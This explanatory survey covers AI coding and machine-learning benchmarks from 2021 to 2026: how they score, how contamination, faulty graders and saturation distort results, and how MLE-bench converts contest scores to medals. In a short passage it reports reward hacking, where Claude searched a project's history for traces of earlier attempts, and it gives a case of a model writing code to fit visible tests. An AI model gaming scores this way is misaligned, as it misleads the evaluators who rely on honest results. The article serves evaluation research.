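# Evaluations of AI coding and machine-learning engineering, 2021 to 2026

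## What these evaluations measure and how their results can mislead

An AI coding evaluation is a test in which a language model writes or changes computer code and a fixed procedure scores the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people can use to compare AI systems. The first widely used benchmarks, from 2021, consisted of short programming exercises. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) describes how later benchmarks moved on to whole files, then to faults in existing software projects, and recently to projects that the AI system must create itself.

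The systems being tested have changed too. In 2021, a model returned text and stopped. Most newer evaluations test agents, which are models that work in steps, running commands and reading the results before they act again. Agents now do ordinary programming work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 code changes that five agents proposed to software projects within six months.

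Coding results also matter in forecasts about AI itself, because AI researchers do much of their work in code. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Coding benchmarks are a large part of the evidence.

### From task to score

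Suppose a small Python library converts written durations into minutes. A user reports that it converts "1h30" to 60 instead of 90, and a volunteer fixes the bug. Years later, a benchmark builder turns the bug report and fix into a test.

The task consists of the user's report and the library's code from just before the repair. The environment is a sealed workspace with the right version of Python, and every attempt starts from the same clean state. The model receives the report as its prompt. On its own it can only produce text, so it runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the workspace and returns the output. In this run the agent searches for the function that reads durations, writes a short script to reproduce the fault, changes three lines, reruns the library's existing tests and submits its change,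 which programmers call a patch.

The grader then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the library and runs two groups of hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The first group comes from the volunteer's original repair. These tests fail on the old code and should pass on the patched code. The second group passed before the patch and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The agent gets no credit if any test in either group fails. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the same double check for SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark built from real bug reports. The score is the percentage of tasks passed, so an agent that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. It usually counts one attempt per task, though some builders report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.

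A score of this kind depends on both the model and the scaffold, so it is of very little use without a description of the set-up. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's published results on one subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Reported scores still vary widely. In October 2026 Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, listed three different "best" scores for a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro: 61.5% on the public tasks under one standard set-up, 51.5% on a private set of tasks, and 89.9% in a collection of figures from model makers.

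A faulty grader can distort a score just as badly. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 scored 42% when the company first ran it on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

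A pass also doesn't guarantee a good repair. If the agent in the invented example had added a special rule for the exact text "1h30", a test that tried only that text would have passed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that maintainers of such projects would have accepted a share of AI patches about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human patches they were shown, all of which their projects had already adopted, and METR adjusted its figures for this.

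### The generations of benchmarks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval, which set the pattern for the first generation of these evaluations. It consists of 164 small problems with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output. The team wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. SWE-bench followed in 2023, using faults from real projects.

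Two later benchmarks from OpenAI test machine-learning work rather than software work. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 research papers without the original code.

Some evaluations from 2026 measure what a single repair cannot show. A brittle fix and a clean one may pass the same tests, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-CI* that the difference shows only when later changes must build on earlier ones. They therefore have agents revise a project over as many as 20 rounds. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the agent a project and a general instruction to improve it, but no bug report, so the agent has to find the weaknesses itself.

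| Year | Benchmark | Typical task | Grader | Builder | Rough human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | HumanEval | Write one short function | Unit tests | Chen, Tworek and colleagues, OpenAI | No estimate; some resemble simple interview questions |
| 2023 | SWE-bench | Fix a reported fault in a real project | Hidden tests | Jimenez and colleagues, university researchers | Under 1 hour for 78% of tasks |
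| 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | The same, after human screening | Hidden tests | OpenAI with SWE-bench's builders | Under 1 hour for about 90% |
| 2024 | MLE-bench | Enter a past machine-learning contest | Ranking against human entrants | Chan and colleagues, OpenAI | 2 to 10 hours for half, without training time |
| 2025 | PaperBench | Rebuild a paper's experiments | Rubric applied by a language model | Starace and colleagues, OpenAI | Several days at least |
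| 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro | Make a larger change to a real project | Hidden tests | Scale AI | Longer than SWE-bench Verified, by design |
| 2026 | SWE-CI | Carry a project through months of changes | Tests after each round | Chen, Xu and colleagues, Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba | No estimate; the real changes took 233 days on average |
| 2026 | SWE-Prometheus | Improve a project with no fault named | Automatic checks and two model judges | Wu and colleagues, universities and companies | No estimate |

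The times in the last column are less reliable than they look, because most are guesses by people who read the task but did not do it. OpenAI's *SWE-b annotation instructions* had reviewers imagine an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that METR had engineers do four of the tasks that reviewers had placed under 15 minutes. Three took longer, at 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the fourth took 8. Four tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and nobody recorded how well those engineers knew the code.

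### Who builds them, and why

AI companies built most of the benchmarks in the table, alone or with others. They use benchmarks to guide product development and to advertise new models, and they prefer high scores at a product launch. They also use benchmarks for safety decisions, where a score that is too low is dangerous because faulty tests can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly because its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, listed autonomous software engineering among the abilities to watch.

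University groups need something new to publish, so in practice they look for abilities that earlier benchmarks missed and that current systems still handle poorly. This probably contributes to the fast turnover that *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes, in which AI systems soon solve each set of tasks and researchers replace it with a harder one.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI want figures that can be compared across companies and years. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes using the same simple prompt and method for every model. METR estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds at a given rate. Neither organization sells models, so their figures are a useful check on the companies' own.

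Data vendors have a commercial reason to build benchmarks. Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, sells training data and testing services to AI companies, and those companies see its work when they adopt one of its benchmarks. A vendor can also pay for private code and expert labour that a university group can rarely afford.

### How a score goes wrong

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one bug report, reproduced the human-written fix, including the exact condition in the code. OpenAI compares this to students who have seen an exam beforehand and will do better than those who haven't, even if they don't remember every answer.

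Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude looked through the project's saved history and found traces of earlier attempts at the same task, which gave it an unfair advantage. Unlike contamination, which happens in training, reward hacking happens during the run, so a careful reader of the agent's log may catch it.

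Some tasks are faulty, so the score ceiling, which is the highest score a capable system could earn honestly, may be below 100%. Brand and Denain judged 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified invalid in 2025, which puts its ceiling at 90% to 95%. OpenAI later had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no system could pass those tasks honestly, the ceiling would be closer to 84%.

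A human baseline is the result that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions, and its usefulness for comparison depends on those conditions. On MLE-bench, for example, agents are compared with people who entered the original contests, sometimes years earlier, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents often have newer technology to work with.

### Two ways a benchmark ends

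A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval is a standard example. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

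That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of tasks. For a benchmark of 500 tasks where the best system scores 80% and the fifth scores 77%, using about 22 tasks gives an expected error of 12 points and an index of 0.94, which is "very high" on their scale. Using all 500 gives an error of under 3 points and an index of 0.26, which is "low". When they repeated the analysis with full task counts, the order of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% kept their category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

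Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the index. It treats the best score so far as the highest achievable score, so it is also high when the leading systems are stuck at similar poor scores. They call this stagnation, and a better model can end it.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because people no longer believe its scores. This does more damage than saturation, because if the tests were faulty or the answers had leaked, every past score needs to be rechecked. When systems saturate a sound benchmark, the earlier results remain valid and the conclusion is that AI can do those tasks.

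A benchmark that models have nearly solved can look like one that is faulty or contaminated. In the six months to February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. In January, Anthropic described models as nearing saturation. OpenAI reviewed the failed tasks, blamed faulty tests and contamination, and stopped reporting the score. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit.

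In an essay written three months after OpenAI's decision, Clark still calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding skill and cites a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That score means the model failed about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty, the model passed at least about 50 tasks that the reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. The reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed well from each project's conventions or remembered the answers. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and bases the forecast on the trend across many of them, which is a fair defence if the other benchmarks do not share the same faults.

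## Short functions checked by unit tests

HumanEval and other benchmarks of its time ask a model for one short, self-contained program and run it against unit tests. Researchers measured faulty tests and leaked answers in these benchmarks long before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

### One problem and its tests

HumanEval gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which is a short description in English of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. Here is one of the 164 problems, slightly reworded, with three tests:

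```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return the sorted, unique elements that appear in both lists."""

assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

Each `assert` line raises an error if the function doesn't return the expected result. The model doesn't see these tests, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues supplied an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They ran the answers in a sandbox, a sealed environment without network access, because generated code can damage the computer that runs it.

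Before this, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts the word sequences two texts share. It works badly for code because a correct program with different variable names may share little text with the reference, while changing `<` to `<=` can break a program but hardly alters its text. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers to the same problems overlapped heavily. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU sometimes fell as accuracy rose. Running the code avoids this problem, and it is also closer to how programmers judge each other's work, since most projects require new code to pass tests.

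### Several attempts at one problem

Chen and colleagues built HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Codex often failed at first and succeeded on a later attempt, so they reported pass@k for several values of k. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k answers to each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result then varies a lot from run to run. They instead generated a larger number of answers, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated for each problem:

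pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k answers from the n, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only wrong answers. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers, 3 of them correct, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no correct answer. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

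The formula is unbiased because it averages over every possible group of five answers, and each group is a fair sample of five attempts. Taking 3/10 as the model's success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The measured failure rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and raising it to the fifth power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100.

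The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none.

The figure for 100 samples assumes that somebody can pick out the correct answer, which is realistic only for a user who already has good tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using a version of Codex that they had trained further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed the tests. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%.

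### MBPP, APPS and CodeContests

A month after HumanEval, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's equivalent, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems. Each problem has three tests, and the median solution is five lines long. Google's largest model solved 59.6% of the problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Only about 17% of individual samples passed, so the 59.6% is not directly comparable with the Codex score, which is about half as high.

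Austin and colleagues also put the three tests into the prompt. In rare cases the model wrote code to fit the tests. When asked to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence of integers, it wrote a function that accepted only 383, because that was the only Woodall number in the tests. To see how often wrong programs passed weak tests, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests, but only 29 by both sets, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

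APPS is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 10,000 problems from coding websites and sorted them into three levels, from exercises such as counting the vowels in a string to problems from advanced student competitions. The average description is 293 words long, and most problems require a complete program. The best model tested, the open model GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition problems. The figure of about 20% in the paper's abstract is the share of individual tests passed on introductory problems.

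Some APPS problems have only two tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 of these that GPT-Neo had apparently solved, and found that eight of the solutions were wrong. They put the rate of false positives below 1% because they divided the eight by all 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. That rate was bound to be low, since the model failed at almost everything. The share of passing solutions that were wrong, eight out of 12, is the figure that shows how far to trust a pass.

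Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, made a similar check in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). They examined one solution to each of 50 HumanEval problems and 50 APPS problems that a fairly small model had apparently solved. About 30% of the HumanEval solutions and 60% of the APPS solutions were wrong.

The CodeContests benchmark uses problems from the competition site Codeforces. Its developers made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing a number or swapping characters, and kept an input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output. This raised the number of tests to about 200 per problem and cut the share of accepted solutions that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Many of the accepted programs were still too slow for the contest's time limits.

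CodeContests also separates training from testing by date. All the training material was public by 14 July 2021, and the 165 test problems appeared after 21 September. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to millions of programs per problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the test problems. In ten simulated contests, its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field.

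### The rise to saturation

HumanEval went from difficult to nearly solved in about three years. The later scores below come from two studies that criticized the benchmark, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) and *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Model | HumanEval score, one attempt | Reported by |
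|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 | 0% | Chen and colleagues |
| 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| 2023 | ChatGPT | 73.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 88.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | Matton and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 90% | Matton and colleagues |
| 2024 | Mistral Large | 92% | Matton and colleagues |

By mid-2024 the benchmark could no longer rank the best models. GPT-4 scored 88.4% in one of these studies and 82% in the other, a larger difference than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. Chance also affects the scores, as a score of 90% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

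Progress on APPS was slower. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a 2025 survey, lists a 2023 method using GPT-4 that solved 71.1% of the introductory problems, 55.0% of the middle-level problems and 23.3% of the competition-level problems. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes HumanEval, MBPP and APPS as "increasingly saturated". That description fits HumanEval better than these APPS scores, although today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

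Researchers still use HumanEval for other purposes. They have translated it into many other programming languages, and a stricter version remains convenient for testing methods. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to measure the effect of different prompts, and *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses it to test a way of combining parallel work by agents. These experiments compare set-ups with each other, so it matters less that the best models already score close to the maximum.

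### More tests, lower scores

The stricter version, HumanEval+, comes from Liu and colleagues' project EvalPlus, which includes the problem shown above as an example. ChatGPT's answer passed the original tests but was wrong. It sorted the shared elements correctly, then converted the list to a set, and Python sets do not keep their elements in order. The small numbers in the original tests happened to stay sorted, but the output was out of order when both input lists were [6, 8, 1].

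EvalPlus finds such inputs automatically. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT each reference solution and had it propose about 30 test inputs that might expose mistakes. A program then produced many more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output as the correct result for each input. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

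This method depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

Nearly all the scores of the 26 models fell. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking also changed, with Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, going from two points behind ChatGPT to almost four points ahead.

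The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut the set to about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong answers by other models. When the researchers instead chose tests that ran every branch of the reference code, a common standard of thoroughness, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original result.

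Extra tests correct only the errors that make scores too high, but unclear problems can also make scores too low. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand, mostly by adding missing details to descriptions and repairing tests, and their largest model's score rose from 63% to 79% on the 100 problems they compared. *MHPP* (2024) attributes 18.8% of the MBPP errors it analyzed to faulty problems.

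### Answers in the training data

Writing HumanEval's problems by hand gave much less protection against leaks once the problems were public. In 2024, Matton and colleagues at Cohere searched GitHub and found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. It compared each solution with the collections character by character, kept the 500 closest matches, and ran those through a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. The Pile contained perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's. The Stack contained perfect matches for 18.9% and 20.8%, although its builders had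 already tried to remove both benchmarks by searching for identical text.

These matches seem to have raised scores. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 30.5% of HumanEval, but 22.6% after Riddell and colleagues removed the problems with perfect matches. This drop alone is weak evidence, because common problems may simply be easier. On MBPP, exposure is the more likely explanation, because StarCoderBase did better on the problems it had seen than on the others, while models trained on the Pile generally did worse on those same problems.

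Estimates of contamination depend on which data is searched. In 2021 Austin and colleagues found that only 3.3% of MBPP problems had more than half the lines of a solution in a single training document, but their training data left out source-code files. *MHPP* reports that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems are contaminated, partly because the crowd workers could consult the internet and took problems from websites.

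Leaks can also come through synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Matton and colleagues trained a Cohere model on a popular synthetic collection containing many problems similar to HumanEval's. Its HumanEval score rose by 9 points, while its score on LBPP, a benchmark of 161 newly written problems, stayed the same. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval but 63% on LBPP, and Mistral Large scored 92% and 50%. These gaps don't measure contamination, because Matton and colleagues had asked for LBPP problems that a strong model could not solve. Mistral Large's drop from first place on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP is better evidence of contamination, though still weak.

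Training a model on benchmark problems doesn't guarantee that it will pass their tests. Zhao's *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes one problem from each of two benchmarks, after a DeepSeek model was trained on a quarter of the problems in both. The model's two answers moved closer to the reference solutions, but only one became correct. A search for copied text would miss this kind of influence.

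### Problems with a date

The most direct defence is to test a model on problems that did not exist when it was trained. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the date split of CodeContests to each model separately. It collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, mostly on LeetCode and AtCoder, and recorded the date of each. A model's score should then include only problems dated after its training cutoff, or after its release if its maker has not published the cutoff.

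The dates also help reveal leaks. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o did worse on problems from after November 2023, when its training data ended. Several other models showed no sharp change over the same months, so the declines cannot be explained just by later problems being much harder. The monthly figures are rough, since the collection averages fewer than 20 LeetCode problems per month, but the size and timing of the DeepSeek model's decline are hard to explain without a leak.

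LiveCodeBench results also cast doubt on high HumanEval scores. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Jain and colleagues found this pattern mainly among fine-tuned open models, which suggests that fine-tuning had prepared them better for HumanEval-style problems than for programming in general.

A date split needs constant updating, because each new problem can enter the next model's training data. A fair comparison also requires problems newer than all the models being compared. Jain and colleagues had to drop every problem from before September 2023 to include the DeepSeek models, which left them with 349. Splitting by date also can't identify new contest problems that closely resemble old ones.

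The collection also lacks problems from the hardest contests. Models in 2024 scored near zero on these, so Jain and colleagues left them out to keep the results informative. This worked at the time, but it made it easier for later models to solve nearly all of the collection.

### BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench, from June 2024, also tests single functions, but its tasks are closer to everyday programming. According to *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), GPT-4 and 20 human experts worked together on its 1,140 tasks, which require several calls to existing software libraries. A typical HumanEval problem needs little beyond basic Python. Each BigCodeBench task comes in two forms, one with a detailed docstring and one with a short, user-style request.

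At first, the tasks were clearly harder than HumanEval's. GPT-4o led the results of 28 June 2024 with 61.1% on the detailed form and 51.1% on the short one, according to the software vendor Klu (2024). GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval that summer.

BigCodeBench's defences against misleading scores are weaker. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task, which run about 99% of the branches in the code. Wrong code can still pass such tests, as the EvalPlus results show. The tasks are also public and fixed, so models can be trained on them, and the benchmark's results page leaves it to model makers to avoid this.

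In 2026, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench belong to an older generation of benchmarks. The detailed LiveCodeBench results from Jain and colleagues stop at models from mid-2024, and in *SWE-CI* Chen and colleagues list it with HumanEval and MBPP among the benchmarks that established single-file tests. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the BigCodeBench project news ends in January 2025, when 163 models had been evaluated. Researchers still use BigCodeBench tasks. For example, *Artificial or Just Artful?* uses the 148 hardest to study whether models bend the rules when they program.

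### What a single function leaves out

Even with harder problems and better tests, the model still receives a complete description and starts with an empty function. The median solution in MBPP is five lines long. A programmer on a real project usually starts with a large amount of other people's code and has to find the right place to change it. Le and colleagues built their tasks from new releases of existing software, where the average project has 363 files and the average release changes 21 of them.

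An isolated function also has no existing users, so a model can't break anything that already worked, and the model doesn't have to interpret a vague request. Contest problems are especially unlike ordinary programming requests in this second respect, because thousands of competitors depend on a precise statement and quickly notice any ambiguity.

Unit tests also do not show whether other people could maintain the code. Chen and colleagues used two automatic measures to compare models' code with human solutions on tasks that the models had solved in *SWE-CI*. Fifteen of 20 models did better than the humans on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on an index of maintainability that penalises complicated logic. Such an index is a crude substitute for an experienced reviewer's judgement.

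SWE-bench addressed the first of these gaps, since each of its tasks starts from a whole project.

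## Data-science problems and machine-learning competitions

Another group of benchmarks tests data science, the work of cleaning, analysing and modelling data. The programs are often short, and much of the difficulty lies in finding the right library function or in running an experiment and learning from its result. A modelling task also has no single correct answer, only better and worse models, so the builders of these benchmarks had to decide how well a model must predict to count as a success.

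### Stack Overflow questions, rewritten

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 problems based on 451 popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The questions cover seven Python libraries, such as NumPy for arrays of numbers and Pandas for tables. The model reads the question, often with the user's faulty code or sample data, and fills a gap in a program. The reference solutions average 3.6 lines.

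Each problem has only 1.6 tests on average, but about 19% of the problems also limit how the model may write its answer. In one, the user wants an efficient calculation on an array. A `for` loop would produce the right numbers too slowly, so the grader rejects any answer that contains one. To check the grading, Lai and colleagues read 2,800 answers by Codex. Only 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, and 0.5% of the rejected ones were right. Similar checks of HumanEval and APPS found much higher error rates, although differences in models and sampling rule out an exact comparison.

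Lai and colleagues rewrote the problems to keep models from answering from memory. They first tested Codex on 20 problems from a set of NumPy exercises that people have copied several thousand times on GitHub, and it got 72.5% of its answers right. Rewording the problems cut this to 50.8%. Changing the required result, for example from the maximum to the minimum, cut it to 23.6%, although the new versions were no harder for a person. In 36% of these cases, Codex still gave the answer to the original problem.

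More than half of DS-1000 therefore consists of altered questions. Codex lost 3.4 points on the reworded questions and 9.0 points on those whose task was changed but kept at the same difficulty. It lost 25.8 points on a third group, but Lai and colleagues had deliberately made those questions harder, so that drop is little evidence of memorization. The 9-point drop suggests that Codex had memorized some Stack Overflow answers, though far fewer than it had memorized from the NumPy exercises. Codex scored 43.3% overall.

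*DSCodeBench* (2025) criticizes DS-1000 for vague questions that include irrelevant chat from the original forum posts. Real users write like that, but a vague question may lead a model to a sensible answer that the tests reject. Publication has also weakened DS-1000's protection against models recalling answers, as it did HumanEval's.

### From writing code to running experiments

In MLAgentBench, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program. Each of the 13 tasks comes with a dataset and a simple working program. The agent can read the files, edit and run the program, look at the result and try again. Chan and colleagues explain that an attempt succeeds if it improves on the supplied program's performance by at least 10%. This rule is easy to apply, but how hard it is to meet depends on the starting point. If the supplied program is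 60% accurate, the agent must reach 66%, but if it is 92% accurate, the agent can't succeed because a 10% gain would require accuracy above 100%.

Agents succeeded far more often on old, widely used datasets than on recent Kaggle contests. Models have read a great deal of code for the old datasets and may be recalling it, but the recent contests may also be harder. *FML-bench* (2025) says that most of the tasks involve a single program file, unlike real projects.

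Three benchmarks from about the same period widened the range of work tested. According to *FML-bench*, DSBench has 466 data-analysis tasks and 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle and ModelOff, a financial-modelling contest. DA-Code gives the agent raw data files, and its tasks include cleaning, exploring and modelling the data. ML-Bench tests whether an agent can write code and run commands for existing machine-learning projects.

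### How MLE-bench rebuilds a contest

MLE-bench measures success against the results of people who entered past Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed contests, dropped those organized by members of the Kaggle community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they chose range from recognizing whale calls to reading ancient scrolls. They estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them and would need more than ten hours for 15.

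Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues split the public training data, usually setting aside 10% as a new test set. They checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. Splitting the data works less well when there is little of it. One contest on kidney images has only eight public training images, three of which make up the new test set.

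The agent receives the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours on a computer with one graphics processor (GPU). It must train a model and submit that model's predictions for the test set, and it may not write the predictions itself. A tool checks the submission's format but does not reveal its score, so the agent has to hold back some training data to judge its own attempts.

### From a raw score to a medal

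Raw scores from different contests cannot be averaged, because one contest may measure accuracy and another the size of an error. Chan and colleagues therefore convert each score into a medal. They find the place the agent would have taken in the final human ranking and apply Kaggle's medal rules, even to contests where Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
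| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In one contest, models predict whether a radar image shows a ship or an iceberg. They are scored by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and lower scores are better. The loss for each image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the score is the average over all images. A model that gives a probability of 50% every time scores 0.693.

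*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 3,330 teams for this contest. Gold extends to 16th place (10 + 0.002 × 3,330 = 16.66, rounded down). The team in that place scored 0.11374, so an agent that scores 0.110 wins gold. Silver extends to 166th place and bronze to 333rd. The headline result of MLE-bench is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, so gold and bronze count the same. If the agent wins a medal in two of three runs, the contest counts as two-thirds of a success.

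This conversion does not show how close an attempt came to a medal. In the iceberg contest, an agent in 334th place wins no medal, even if its score almost equals that of the team in 333rd. The share of teams that earn medals also varies between contests. In a contest with 50 teams, 20th place earns bronze, while in the iceberg contest an agent must beat nine-tenths of the field to earn any medal.

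### The first results

The best system in October 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median human entrant in 29.4%. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle contests, writes several programs, runs them, and keeps repairing or improving the most promising ones until time runs out. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8% for the scaffold from MLAgentBench. OpenHands and the MLAgentBench scaffold often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day.

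Many failures had little to do with machine learning. GPT-4o in AIDE produced a valid submission only 54.9% of the time, and agents often crashed their own runs by filling the computer's memory or disk. Adding a second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's medal rate to 11.8%.

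Allowing eight attempts per contest helped more, doubling o1-preview's medal rate to 34.1%. The model could therefore produce medal-winning work in about a third of the contests, but not reliably.

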